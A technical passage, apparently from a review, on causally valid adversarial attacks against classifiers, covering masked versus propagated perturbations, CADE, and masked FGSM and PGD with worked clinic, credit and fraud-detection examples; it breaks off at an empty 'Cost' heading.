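On CIFAR-10, the added term raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 51.92% to 54.44% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 83.56% to 80.42%. With a larger network, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 49.58% to 51.56%. Gains of this size are consistent with the explanation but do not establish it, and neither method offers a guarantee like deep CAMA's.

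The graph also does not determine which changes are admissible. It has an arrow from Y to E and none from E to Y, so changing E cannot change the label. The permitted set is the usual norm ball, which Zhang, Gong and colleagues justify by assuming that people cannot perceive the perturbations.

### Does the picture cause the label?

With images, it is not obvious whether the label comes before or after the pixels. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) describes three ways to collect labelled digits. An experimenter can give a writer a list of digits to draw, in which case the label causes the image. A writer can choose the digits and record a label alongside each, so the choice causes both image and label. Or a person can classify finished images, in which case the image causes the label. The resulting datasets could look the same, but under the causal rule an attacker may change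 pixels in the first two cases and none in the third.

The case for treating the label as a cause of the image is strongest in medicine. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), in a dialogue between two students, gives the example of predicting a tumour biopsy result from the patient's X-ray. Nobody produced the biopsy result by looking at the X-ray, and editing the image file cannot affect the tumour. Every pixel is therefore an effect of the target or of some other factor that doesn't matter here, so a gradient attack on the pixels is valid even though the attacker computes it from the biopsy result.

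There is also statistical evidence that labels cause images. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reports that extra unlabelled images help a classifier in many experiments. We would expect this if labels cause images, but generally not if images cause labels through a mechanism unrelated to how images arise. The evidence is indirect because a careful annotator's label nearly always matches the fact behind the image, so it would show nearly the same statistics even though the annotator chose it by looking at the image.

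On its own, this reading counts too many changes as valid attacks. An attacker could redraw a 3 as a perfect 5, and the label would still be 3 because the writer intended a 3. But no one could recover that label from the new image, so a model that predicts 5 has not really malfunctioned.

The opposite reading fits datasets that people labelled by looking at pictures. One of the students in *Invariant Risk Minimization* argues that most supervised learning is of this kind, since the model is meant to imitate annotators' judgement, and that using several annotators per image makes this judgement close to a fixed function of the pixels. The correct label for an altered image is then the one annotators would give it, so the correct label for the redrawn 3 is now 5. Every pixel also becomes a potential cause of the target, so S is empty and no pixel attack is valid under the strict rule.

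That conclusion is hard to accept, because a classifier that gives a different answer after an invisible change to the image has plainly failed to imitate the annotators. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* treats such failures as evidence against the view that images cause labels. But the failures show only that the trained network differs from the annotators' function. They aren't evidence about whether that function exists. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* allows for this difference when it notes that attacks may exploit a model's imperfect approximation of a causal mechanism.

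An evaluator can relax the strict rule here, as for small changes to a parent. Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, draw an arrow from the image to Y and accept a perturbation δ only if

P(Y | do(X = x + δ)) = P(Y | do(X = x)).

Tang and colleagues allow an attack to change pixels as long as the pixels' causal effect on the answer stays the same. To illustrate this, they built a toy dataset in which geometric shapes determine the class and coloured blocks only correlate with it. A PGD attack on an ordinarily trained network mainly altered the blocks. Against a network trained with their method, the attack had to alter the shapes, which their condition does not allow.

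To check the condition on real photographs, an evaluator would need to know how annotators respond to every altered image. In practice, Tang and colleagues use a small norm ball and assume that no change inside it alters the image's meaning. If labels are judgements, the perturbation budget has to ensure that the attack is valid, as the causal graph does for tabular data. The attack is then valid only if small changes preserve the class.

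*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* proposes a compromise in which hidden variables cause both the image and the label. Part of its argument is that changing the image changes the label and changing the label changes the image, which would require a causal loop unless the two have a common cause. But if a common cause were their only connection, changing one would not affect the other. Distinguishing two labels explains both effects without a loop. The digit a writer intends causes the image, and the image causes the digit a reader sees.

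The same distinction resolves the original worry about FGSM and PGD. In the graph of Zhang and colleagues, Y causes the image, so changing the image cannot change Y, whether or not the attacker knows Y. Their warning about a changed class makes sense only if the class is what people see in the altered image. In that case, a perturbation chosen without knowing the label could also change the class, for example by rotating a 6 until it looks like a 9.

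## Holding the other variables fixed or letting the consequences follow

If a technician replaces the clinic's instrument with one whose offset is 1 higher, the patient's reading also rises by 1, because the offset is one of its causes. A masked attack changes admissible variables and holds every other input at its old value, so it could raise the offset but leave the reading unchanged. A propagated attack changes the same variables and then recomputes everything they cause.

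The clinic's model predicts ŷ = 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 0.5·x3. The table shows what happens when one variable rises by η.

| Variable raised by η | Prediction, others fixed | Prediction, consequences follow | True severity, consequences follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading x2 (child) | +0.5η | +0.5η | 0 |
| Offset x3 (co-parent) | −0.5η | 0 | 0 |
| Exposure x1 (parent) | +0.5η | +η | +η |

The reading causes no other input, so an attack on it is the same whether the other inputs are held fixed or allowed to respond. Raising the offset by η also raises the reading by η. The higher reading adds 0.5η to the prediction, and the model's correction for the offset subtracts 0.5η, so the prediction doesn't change. The two effects cancel for any coefficients in the clinic's equations, because the best predictor's weight on the offset is always −b times its weight on the reading, where b is the change in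 the reading per unit change in the offset.

Exposure is not admissible, but it follows a similar pattern. A real rise of η in exposure raises severity by η, and severity raises the reading by η. The prediction gains 0.5η from each of the two inputs, so it rises by η, as the true value does, and the model makes no new error.

The masked attack on the offset therefore finds an error of 0.5η that replacing the instrument would never cause. This error could occur in practice only if someone could change the offset without changing the reading.

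### When a masked attack is a real intervention

An attacker could do this by replacing the instrument and lowering the reading by η to hide the replacement. This is a joint intervention on both variables, with the reading set to its old value. The masked attack describes it correctly only if the reading is admissible too.

In general, a masked attack on S gives the same row as a joint intervention on S if no variable in S directly or indirectly causes an input outside S. A joint intervention replaces only the equations for the variables in S. An input with no cause in S therefore has the same parent values and noise as before, so it keeps its value. An input with a cause in S will usually change, and a row with its old value could not then have come from the intervention. In the clinic example, {reading} and {reading, offset} meet this condition, but {offset} does not.

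The condition always holds if the attacker can reach every input. S then contains all inputs that are not ancestors of the target, so any input outside S is an ancestor. If a variable in S caused one of those ancestors, it would also be an ancestor of the target and could not be in S.

Problems therefore arise only when S omits an input that is not an ancestor. This can happen because the attacker cannot reach that input, or because the evaluator allowed changes only to children and co-parents. Under that narrower rule, S includes the reading but not the triage code, which software computes from the reading. A masked attack would then produce a row with a new reading and an outdated code.

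*Algorithmic Recourse* proves a similar result about advice to people a model has rejected. If the advice is to change certain features and assumes that all others stay fixed, it is generally guaranteed to produce the predicted feature values only if the changed features have no descendants. Otherwise, people must also keep the descendants from changing, which can be expensive. In one example, farmers move a rice paddy 100 metres uphill, which cools it by about 1 °C. To keep the old temperature, they would need something like a climate-controlled greenhouse.

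Someone who falsifies the offset in the clinic's database does not alter the device, so the reading stays the same and the masked attack is correct. But if software later computes other columns from the falsified one, those columns may change too. Only an attacker who edits the final table, after all such calculations, can ignore consequences altogether.

### Computing the consequences for one case

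When S does not meet the condition, the evaluator has to work out how the other inputs would respond in the particular case. Cai and colleagues do this with Pearl's three-step procedure of abduction, action and prediction. Suppose a patient has exposure 2, severity 3, offset 1 and reading 3.5, and the attacker raises the offset to 2.

1. Abduction recovers the noise terms from the observed values. Here u_y = 3 − 2 = 1 and u2 = 3.5 − 1 − 3 = −0.5.
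2. Action replaces the equation for the offset with x3 := 2.
3. Prediction runs the remaining equations with the recovered noise. The new reading is 2 + 3 − 0.5 = 4.5.

"Prediction" in the third step refers to the consequences of the intervention, not to the output of the clinic's model. The clinic's model predicts a severity of 2.25 both before and after this attack. A masked attack would leave the reading at 3.5 and lower the predicted severity to 1.75. The new row describes the same patient with a different instrument because the noise terms carry over; if they were drawn again, the row would describe a different patient.

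If noise enters each equation by addition, *Algorithmic Recourse* reduces the steps to one formula for every variable that nobody intervenes on:

new value = old value + f(new parents) − f(old parents).

In the clinic example, severity cancels out of this difference because it has not changed and its effect is added to the offset's. If the two interacted, the evaluator would need to know severity to compute the new reading, but test data normally include it as the label.

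Cai and colleagues build the procedure into an attack called CADE, for Counterfactual ADversarial Examples. In their credit example, changing an applicant's income and leaving the debt-to-income ratio alone gives an impossible row. CADE represents the causal model as

f(x) = Aᵀf(x) + u,

where A contains the weight of each arrow in the graph and f is an invertible transformation of the variables. Rearranging gives the noise, u = (I − Aᵀ)f(x), which CADE computes once at the start. At each step it uses the gradient of the loss to change the variables in S and cuts the change back to the budget. It then recomputes the other variables from their parents and the stored noise. A single pass updates only direct effects, so CADE repeats the pass as many times as the graph has levels. There is also a version for attackers without access to any model, which makes random changes to the variables in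 S and computes the consequences in the same way.

A propagated attack needs the equations as well as the graph, and errors in the equations can be mistaken for errors in the model. Suppose the evaluator wrongly estimates that raising the offset by 1 raises the reading by only 0.8. The propagated attack then moves the prediction by 0.4η − 0.5η = −0.1η, although the real effect is zero. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that obtaining the causal process is still an open challenge. If the attacker can plausibly reach the affected inputs, including them in S and using a masked attack is therefore safer, because a masked attack requires only the graph.

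### Why co-parents alone do little damage

The result for the offset is a special case of a proposition about any predictor that has learned p(y | x) exactly. Cai and colleagues start from Proposition 1, the Markov blanket result, in which every factor that does not contain y cancels. In Proposition 2, they determine which interventions change p(y | x).

Intervening on a child of severity changes p(y | x). When an attacker sets the reading without regard to severity, p(reading | severity, offset) is replaced by a factor that does not contain severity, so it also cancels. The original and new versions of p(y | x) could agree everywhere only if the original factor did not depend on severity either. The reading would then not be a child of severity, which contradicts the graph.

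Intervening on a co-parent that is not also a child of y does not change p(y | x). The intervention replaces only the co-parent's own factor, which cancels as it does in deep CAMA. The children's factors stay the same because their equations do. The same reasoning applies to parents of y, which explains why the clinic's model stays correct when exposure really changes.

Cai and colleagues conclude that an attacker should intervene on children, or on children and co-parents together. Zhang and colleagues count an attack on co-parents alone as valid and present robustness to it as an advantage of deep CAMA. The two positions are compatible because the attack is valid even though a model that has learned p(y | x) exactly needs no correction afterwards.

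They differ on what protects a model. Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary networks are vulnerable because they feed parents, children and co-parents into one function and so cannot use the stable mechanism that produces the children. When the researchers shifted the co-parents in synthetic data and let the children respond, an ordinary network's accuracy fell drastically as the shift grew. But by Proposition 2, an ordinary network with the exact p(y | x) would be just as safe as deep CAMA. Accuracy probably fell because large shifts produced inputs unlike the training data, for which the network had never learned the right probabilities. The clinic's linear formula avoids this problem because it remains correct at any offset. An attack on co-parents is therefore still worth running on a trained model, to check how far from the training data its probabilities stay accurate.

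Changing a co-parent can increase even an exact model's error, so "harmless" needs a qualification. Suppose the co-parent is the instrument's battery level, and a low battery raises the variance of the reading's noise from 1 to 9. A model that accounts for the battery level gives the reading less weight and remains the best possible predictor, but its mean squared error rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Proposition 2 guarantees that p(y | x) stays correct, but the distribution can become wider. In the linear example, the offset does not increase the error because the model can subtract it completely.

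### A test with and without propagation

Cai and colleagues tested these predictions on a synthetic dataset they call SynMeasurement, in which every noise term has mean 0 and variance 1:

- x_A = u_A (a more distant ancestor)
- x_P1 = x_A + u_P1 and x_P2 = x_A + u_P2 (parents)
- y = x_P1 + x_P2 + u_y (target)
- x_CP = u_CP (co-parent)
- x_C1 = x_CP + 4y + u_C1 (first child)
- x_C2 = x_C1 + y + u_C2 (second child)
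- x_D = x_C1 + x_C2 + u_D (descendant of both children)

Four models predicted y from the other seven variables: a linear model, a neural network with one hidden layer of 32 units, and a second version of each, adversarially trained with PGD. The attacks targeted the co-parent, the first child, or both children, with budgets from 5% to 50% of each variable's range. Cai and colleagues compared attacks with and without propagation by the root mean squared error they caused.

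Propagated attacks on the co-parent had no effect on any of the models. Attacks on the children caused large errors, and attacking the first child alone did almost as much damage as attacking both. Propagated attacks on the children were also stronger than masked ones, even though masked attacks can produce rows that could never occur.

The best predictor for these equations explains most of this pattern. It combines three independent estimates of y: one from the parents, one from x_C1 − x_CP and one from x_C2 − x_C1. Weighting each by its precision gives

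ŷ = (x_P1 + x_P2 − 4x_CP + 3x_C1 + x_C2) / 18.

| Variable raised by η | Prediction, others fixed | Prediction, consequences follow |
|---|---|---|
| Co-parent | −0.22η | 0 |
| First child | +0.17η | +0.22η |

When the first child rises and the second stays put, the difference between them shrinks. The smaller difference lowers the model's prediction of y, which partly undoes the attack. When the second child rises too, this opposing effect disappears and the attack is a third stronger. Cai and colleagues give the same general explanation, that unchanged consequences work against the attack.

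The formula also explains why adding the second child has so little effect. The second child's standard deviation, and therefore its budget, is about 1.25 times the first child's. But changing both by their full budgets moves the ideal prediction only about 6% further than changing the first child and letting the second follow.

Propagation also strengthened the attack on both children. The ideal predictor does not explain this, because it gives no weight to x_D, the only variable left to respond. The trained models had probably learned to use x_D anyway, which would give a propagated attack another weakness to exploit.

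Propagation can therefore make an attack stronger or weaker, depending on the model's weights. If the set of perturbed inputs violates the condition, the damage from a masked attack is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the damage from the real intervention.

### What the budget measures

CADE limits how far the variables in S can move, but it doesn't limit the resulting changes in other variables, which the equations determine. An evaluator could instead limit how far the whole row moves. Of two attacks, the one that moves the variables in S less can move the whole row more.

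*Algorithmic Recourse* gives the example of a lender that scores applicants by adding their salary to five times their bank balance, and approves loans at a score of $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 scores $200,000. If changing the salary doesn't affect the balance, the smallest change that gets the loan is an extra $5,000 in the bank. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, and the score reaches the threshold. The raise moves the applicant's data further from the original values than the deposit does. However, the change the applicant makes directly is about half as large with the raise as with the deposit, when each is measured as a share of that variable's range.

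The type of intervention also matters when S contains both a cause and its effect. A hard intervention stops a variable's causes from influencing it, whereas an additive one adds a shift to the variable's equation, so its causes still influence it. Suppose the clinic's attacker may intervene on the reading and the offset with an ℓ∞ budget of ε.

With hard interventions, the attacker raises the reading by ε and lowers the offset by ε, which moves the prediction by ε. With additive interventions, a shift to the offset passes through to the reading and cancels, so only the shift to the reading moves the prediction, by at most 0.5ε. To produce the same row as the hard attack, an additive attack would have to shift the reading's equation by 2ε, because lowering the offset by ε also lowers the reading by ε. The measured damage therefore differs by a factor of two, even though the model and the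 nominal budget are the same.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, put the budget on additive interventions. Their subject is advice to rejected applicants, which should still work if the applicant's data are slightly wrong or change slightly. They define the neighbourhood of a row x as

B(x) = {CF(x, Δ) : ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε},

where CF(x, Δ) is the row that results from adding the shifts Δ to the equations and following the consequences. If savings equal income plus noise, an ℓ2 budget no longer gives a circle around the applicant. It gives a slanted ellipse that extends furthest towards rows where income and savings rise or fall together. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider this more informative, since income rarely falls while savings rise.

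For linear equations and a linear score with weights w, they show that robust advice must clear a threshold higher by ε‖Jᵀw‖\*. The matrix J describes how shifts pass through the equations once the applicant has acted on the advice, and ‖·‖\* is the dual norm, which for ℓ2 is Euclidean length. The same calculation without any advice shows how the neighbourhood affects a score's sensitivity. A score that adds income and savings can move by up to 2.24ε within the ellipse, compared with 1.41ε within the circle. A score that subtracts savings from income can move by at most ε within the ellipse and 1.41ε within the circle. A causal budget therefore makes a score look more fragile if it adds inputs that move together, and less fragile if it takes their difference.

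In *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces*, Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues (2023) apply the perturbation budget to the noise terms. They convert a row to its noise terms, draw a ball of radius Δ around them and convert every point in the ball back to a row. If the noise is additive, shifting a noise term is the same as shifting the variable's equation, so for continuous variables the resulting set matches the neighbourhood of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues.

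Unlike other attributes, sensitive attributes such as sex keep their observed values in the converted row, and the distance between any two values of such an attribute is zero. The set around a woman's record therefore includes the record she would have had as a man, with all the effects of that change on other variables, even when Δ is zero.

Both neighbourhoods allow changes to causes of the target, so neither guarantees a valid attack. In one of the synthetic datasets of Ehyaei and colleagues, a sensitive attribute s is 0 or 1, x1 = 2s + u1 and x2 = s − x1 + u2. The probability of a positive label rises with x1 + x2, which equals s + u2. Changing s from 0 to 1 therefore makes a positive label more likely, and a model that changes its prediction in response may be correct. Ehyaei and colleagues require the same decision for both records on grounds of fairness. A causal perturbation set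 can include changes whose consequences are realistic but which also change the correct answer.

Their experiments also show that having a causal set does not guarantee a successful defence. On the Adult dataset, a standard collection of demographic records, changing the inputs within the causal set could change the decision for 21% of people under ordinary training. Under adversarial training over the set, the figure was 23%. A penalty term that Ehyaei and colleagues derived from it lowered the figure to 7%, and accuracy fell from 80% to 78%.

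In fraud detection, the evaluator knows many of the equations exactly because programmers wrote them. Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, studied a credit card system with about 250 computed features, such as the number of payments a card has made in the last 24 hours. A fraudster can change the amount, time, location or card, but cannot edit these totals directly. If spending on a card in the last hour totals 1,200, including the current payment of 100, reducing that payment to 50 lowers the total to 1,150. Raising the 24-hour payment count from 5 to 12 would require moving other payments into that period, which would change other totals too.

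Melo and colleagues set the budget on the raw fields because fraudsters control those fields and pay to change them. After interviewing fraud experts, they gave each change a cost in points, with all the largest changes together totalling 100. Disguising the network is 3 points, faking a location is 4, changing the time is up to 18, changing the amount is up to 26, and using a completely different card is 49. Switching cards is one action for someone with a list of stolen cards, but it can reset dozens of totals at once, so a budget on the full row would treat it as a very large change.

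Even with known formulas, recomputing every total for every trial attack was too slow. They updated simple sums exactly, estimated time-based totals with lookup tables and regression models, and dropped the features they could not estimate well. Adversarial training with these propagated attacks prevented a loss of about 30% in detection performance under moderately large attacks. On data without attacks, it reduced detection performance by between 4% and 7%.

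## FGSM and PGD when only some variables may move

An attacker who may change the clinic's reading and offset must choose how far and in which direction to move each one. With FGSM, the attacker uses a single gradient to choose, and with PGD, a series of gradients. If the other inputs stay fixed, the attacker can restrict either attack to S by discarding the gradient components for inputs outside S, but if those inputs respond to the changes, the attacker needs a different gradient.

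### The original algorithms

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced FGSM in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to test their suspicion that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly near any given input and so share the weakness of linear models.

Write gᵢ for the derivative of the loss with respect to input i. If the loss were exactly linear near x, a change δ would raise it by the sum of the products gᵢ·δᵢ. The best choice under an ℓ∞ budget is then the same as for a linear model, with gradients in place of weights:

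δ = ε·sign(g).

The linearised loss then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. For logistic regression, a linear classifier, Goodfellow and colleagues point out that this step is the most damaging one within the budget. Their logistic regression model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of attacked ones, with ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. With the same budget, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits. Neural networks seem to be linear enough for the attack to work, though they are not exactly linear.

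*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* offers FGSM as a cheap method, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that it was "designed to be fast, rather than optimal". PGD, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, spends more computation on the same problem. It takes a step of size α, recomputes the gradient at the new point and steps again:

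xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(g(xᵗ))).

Here Π is the projection, which moves a point outside the permitted set to the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ budget, it clips each input's total change to between −ε and ε. PGD can start from the original input or from a random point within the budget. Evaluators often run it from several random points and keep the most damaging result.

PGD's steps must together be long enough to cross the permitted set. A tutorial for Captum, a software library for examining neural networks, uses seven steps of 0.02 with a perturbation limit ε of 0.13. The steps cover 0.14 in total, just enough to reach the edge from the original input. A run that starts at a random point may need to cover up to 2ε.

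### Masking the step

Masked FGSM uses the same formula for the variables in S and leaves the rest alone:

δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ) if i is in S, and δᵢ = 0 otherwise.

The derivation doesn't change, because inputs outside S contribute nothing to the sum. The first-order gain is now ε times the sum of the absolute gradients over S. In Captum, an evaluator can supply S to either attack as a mask of zeros and ones that marks which inputs may change.

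For the patient with exposure 2, severity 3, offset 1 and reading 3.5, the clinic's model, ŷ = 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 0.5·x3, predicts 2.25. This is too low, so the attacker tries to lower it further. With ε = 0.2, FGSM gives the following results.

| Inputs that may move | Exposure | Reading | Offset | New prediction | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 | 1.95 | −0.3 |
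| Reading and offset | 0 | −0.2 | +0.2 | 2.05 | −0.2 |
| Reading only | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 2.15 | −0.1 |

These are the largest possible shifts for this budget. The gradient of the squared error is −0.75 for exposure, −0.75 for the reading and +0.75 for the offset. When the reading and offset may move, the first-order gain is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.30. The squared error actually rises by 0.34, from 0.5625 to 0.9025. The linear approximation misses the extra 0.04 because it ignores the upward curvature of the squared error.

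For a linear classifier, we can compute robust accuracy from the formula without running an attack. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and the classifier errs when it is negative. With two classes, the margin is linear in the inputs, and an attack can lower it by at most ε times the sum of its absolute weights over S. If a row's margin is larger than this bound, no masked attack can make the classifier err on that row.

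In masked PGD, the attacker must apply the mask to the random start and to every step. If the start is unmasked, it changes exposure, and the masked steps never change it back. Running ordinary PGD and resetting the forbidden inputs at the end gives a different attack, because the later gradients are computed on rows where those inputs have already changed.

For example, suppose the loss changes by 0.1·δ1 − δ1·δ2 + δ2, only the first variable is admissible, and ε = 0.3. Ordinary PGD raises δ2, and once δ2 exceeds 0.1, the gradient for δ1 becomes negative, so the run ends at δ1 = −0.3. Resetting δ2 to zero then leaves the loss 0.03 lower than before the attack. If the attacker masks every step instead, δ2 stays at zero, δ1 rises to 0.3, and the loss increases by 0.03.

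Within a single sign step, it makes no difference whether the attacker masks the gradient before or after taking signs. The sign of zero is zero, and the sign of each remaining entry depends only on that entry. This is not true of steps that divide by the length of the gradient. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, describes a one-step variant of FGSM that divides the gradient by its ℓ2 norm. Writing g_S for the gradient with the entries outside S set to zero, the two orders give

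- mask, then normalise: δ = ε·g_S / ‖g_S‖, which has length ε
- normalise, then mask: δ = ε·g_S / ‖g‖, which is shorter whenever an excluded input has a non-zero gradient.

The three gradients in the clinic example are equal in size. If only the reading may move, normalising the gradient before removing the other two inputs shortens the step to 1/√3, or 58%, of the budget. With ε = 0.2, the prediction shifts by 0.058 instead of 0.1. The more the model depends on excluded inputs, the more of the budget goes unused, so the model looks most robust to changes in S when it depends heavily on causes. With PGD, the wrong order only makes each step shorter, and enough extra steps make up for it. The survey also describes a variant that divides by the largest absolute gradient, which causes the same problem if that gradient belongs to an excluded input.

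### Sending the gradient through the causal equations

If a variable in S causes an input outside S, a masked gradient describes a row that the intervention would not produce. Let η be the changes the attacker makes directly to the variables in S, and let x(η) be the row once the other inputs have responded. The attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to η, and the chain rule gives it as

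∂L/∂ηᵢ = Σⱼ gⱼ·∂xⱼ/∂ηᵢ.

The total gradient for variable i is its own gradient gᵢ plus the gradient of each input that responds to it, multiplied by the size of that response. In matrix form this is Jᵀg, where J contains all the responses. An evaluator who writes the causal equations as code does not need to work out J, because the software that computes the model's gradients can also differentiate the equations.

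Propagated FGSM then has four steps:

1. Recover the noise terms from the original row.
2. Compute the gradient with respect to η at the original row.
3. Move each variable in S by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Recompute the other inputs from the causal equations and the recovered noise.

Propagated PGD recovers the noise once, then repeats the other three steps with step size α. In each iteration, it projects η back to within the budget before recomputing the other inputs.

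The masked and propagated gradients can have opposite signs. Suppose the clinic's model has weights 0.5 on exposure, 0.5 on the reading and −0.3 on the offset, so it corrects too little for the offset, perhaps because training penalised large weights. The attacker wants to raise the prediction, and can swap the instrument but cannot edit the reading. The masked gradient of the prediction with respect to the offset is −0.3. Raising the offset by 1 also raises the reading by 1, so the propagated gradient is −0.3 + 0.5 = +0.2. With ε = 0.2, the possible attacks are as follows.

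| Gradient used | Other inputs | Offset | Reading | Change in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | held fixed | −0.2 | 0 | +0.06 |
| Masked | allowed to respond | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.04 |
| Propagated | allowed to respond | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.04 |

In the middle row, someone chooses the change with masked FGSM and then makes it in the real clinic, and the prediction moves the wrong way. PGD with the masked gradient has the same problem, because every step has the same wrong sign and the run ends at the same place.

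The risk is greatest for the co-parents of a well-trained model. With the ideal weights, the propagated gradient on the offset is exactly zero. A learned weight of −0.49 instead of −0.5 makes it +0.01, and a weight of −0.51 makes it −0.01. The masked gradient is close to −0.5 in both cases, so an attacker who follows its sign picks the damaging direction about half the time.

CADE, the attack by Cai and colleagues, appears to have this weakness. In the algorithm in their appendix, each step differentiates the loss only with respect to the intervened variables, and their text describes "freezing the gradients" of the others. The attack therefore uses the masked direction, even though it propagates the change when it computes the resulting row. This does little harm in their SynMeasurement experiment, where the ideal predictor's masked and propagated gradients for the first child have the same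 sign. Their finding that attacks on the co-parent had no effect probably also holds for the linear models, because if the propagated gradient had been large, moving the co-parent in the wrong direction would still have changed the error.

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) do use the propagated gradient in *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure*. Their attack on tabular classifiers learns ten approximate causal models from the data and averages the responses they predict. The attacker shifts each variable, and each shift passes to the variable's descendants. Zhou and colleagues prove that, with the variables ordered from causes to effects, J has ones on its diagonal and zeros above it. Each variable's propagated gradient is therefore its own gradient plus terms from its descendants only.

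One advantage of this is called "gradient borrowing". An attacker can use a variable that the model ignores if that variable causes something the model relies on. The clinic's best model without the offset is ⅔·x1 + ⅓·x2. If someone adds the offset as an input with weight zero, its masked gradient is zero and masked FGSM does not change it. Its propagated gradient is ⅓, because swapping the instrument changes the reading and the model doesn't correct for the change.

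The experiments don't show how much this helps in practice. On a dataset of phishing web addresses, robust accuracy was 10.3% under the full attack and 23.3% under a version of PGD that ignored causal structure. Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to structural guidance. But they count an attacked row as a correct prediction if it violates their limit on implausible rows, and 35.6% of the PGD rows did so, compared with 1.5% for the full attack. Part of the gap could therefore come from this scoring rule and not from a better gradient.

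On synthetic data with a chain of causes, PGD was slightly stronger, leaving 12.5% accuracy compared with 13.9% for the other attack, but it violated the causal equations far more. The labels in these tests are functions of the inputs, so both attacks could change the correct label. The chain rule applies whichever variables the attacker may move, and an evaluator can use it with S restricted to admissible variables.

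### Where FGSM and PGD differ

If both the model and the causal equations are linear, the prediction is a linear function of η. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so every PGD step goes in the same direction as the FGSM step, and both methods end at the same point. This holds for both masked and propagated attacks, as long as PGD starts from the original input and takes enough steps.

With squared error, FGSM can fail even in the linear case. For the patient with exposure 2, offset 1 and no noise, the clinic's model predicts the severity of 2 exactly. The error is zero, so the gradient of the squared error is also zero. FGSM therefore leaves the inputs unchanged, although an attacker who may move the reading and offset by 0.2 could shift the prediction by 0.2 in either direction.

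A random start lets PGD move when the error is zero, but it can weaken the attack when the error is small but not zero. Suppose the prediction is 0.05 too low and the random start raises it by 0.1. The prediction is now 0.05 too high, so PGD keeps raising it and ends 0.15 too high, whereas FGSM would have made it 0.25 too low. For a model that predicts a number, it is safer to try pushing the prediction both up and down and keep the larger error.

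With curved functions, FGSM can overshoot. Suppose the margin after changing one admissible variable by δ is

0.1 − δ + 2δ²,

and the budget is 0.5. The slope at δ = 0 is −1, so FGSM raises δ to 0.5. The margin there is 0.1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.1, exactly where it began, and the classifier is still right. PGD with steps of 0.05 reaches δ = 0.25, where the margin is −0.025 and the classifier is wrong. Any δ between about 0.14 and 0.36 would have worked. FGSM would therefore have succeeded with a budget of 0.3, although it fails with the larger budget of 0.5. If robust accuracy under FGSM rises as the budget grows, overshooting is a likely reason.

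The curvature in this example could come from the model or from the causal equations. Suppose the model is linear, but raising an instrument setting by δ raises the reading by δ − 2δ². If each unit of the reading lowers the margin by 1, the result is the same formula. FGSM linearises the causal equations once, at the original row, so it treats the reading as if it kept rising at its initial rate. PGD linearises them again at every step, so it updates that rate as the response levels off. FGSM may therefore miss the worst propagated attack even when the model is linear.

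FGSM can also stall at a point where the gradient is zero. Let the margin be

0.1 − 2·δ1·δ2,

with both variables admissible and a budget of 0.3. Changing either variable alone does nothing, so both gradients are zero at the start. FGSM does not move, and neither does PGD if it starts from the original input. From a random start such as δ1 = 0.1 and δ2 = 0.05, PGD raises both variables to 0.3, where the margin is 0.1 − 0.18 = −0.08.

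Some random starts fail even here. If δ1 and δ2 start with opposite signs, each step moves both towards zero. If they cross zero in the same step, they jump back and forth across it forever. With a step size of 0.05, this happens for one random start in twelve. With five independent starts, the chance that all fail is about one in 250,000.

*On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) discusses the same problem for a continuous version of PGD, which stops wherever the gradient is zero, whether at a maximum or a saddle point. At a saddle point, the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, as it does here. The paper proposes a push in the direction in which the loss curves upwards most steeply. In this example, that means raising or lowering both variables together, which leads directly to a successful attack.

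*Adversarial Examples* (2017), another survey, describes RAND-FGSM, which adds randomness to the one-step attack too. In the stalled example, a random half-step followed by a half-step along the gradient would succeed half the time, when the random half-step moves both variables in the same direction.

Overshooting and stalling can both happen when every input may move. In experiments on images, Mądry and colleagues found that the initial gradient can also mislead. Some successful perturbations pointed partly against it, and perturbations matched it less closely as the budget grew. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The final losses were tightly clustered even though the endpoints were far apart, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The same may not hold for a table with a few admissible columns and curved causal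 equations.

Restricting the attack to S can make stalling more common. With all inputs available, FGSM stalls completely only if every gradient is zero. Suppose a third variable enters the margin above, making it 0.1 − 2·δ1·δ2 − δ3. Unrestricted FGSM raises δ3 by 0.3, and the margin falls to −0.2. If the third variable is a cause of the target, masked FGSM cannot perturb it and stalls again, even though a valid attack on the other two variables exists.

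The restriction may also lead evaluators to use larger budgets. In a linear model, an attacker who may move only 10 of 784 equally weighted inputs needs 78 times the budget to shift the output as far as an attacker who may move them all. Budgets in tabular experiments are much larger than the 8/255 (3% of the scale) usual for CIFAR-10. Cai and colleagues go up to 50% of each variable's range, and Zhou and colleagues use 0.5 on inputs scaled from 0 to 1. A linear approximation that works over 3% of a variable's range may well fail over half of it. Relying on FGSM alone is therefore risky, because a weak attack overstates robustness.

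### Cost

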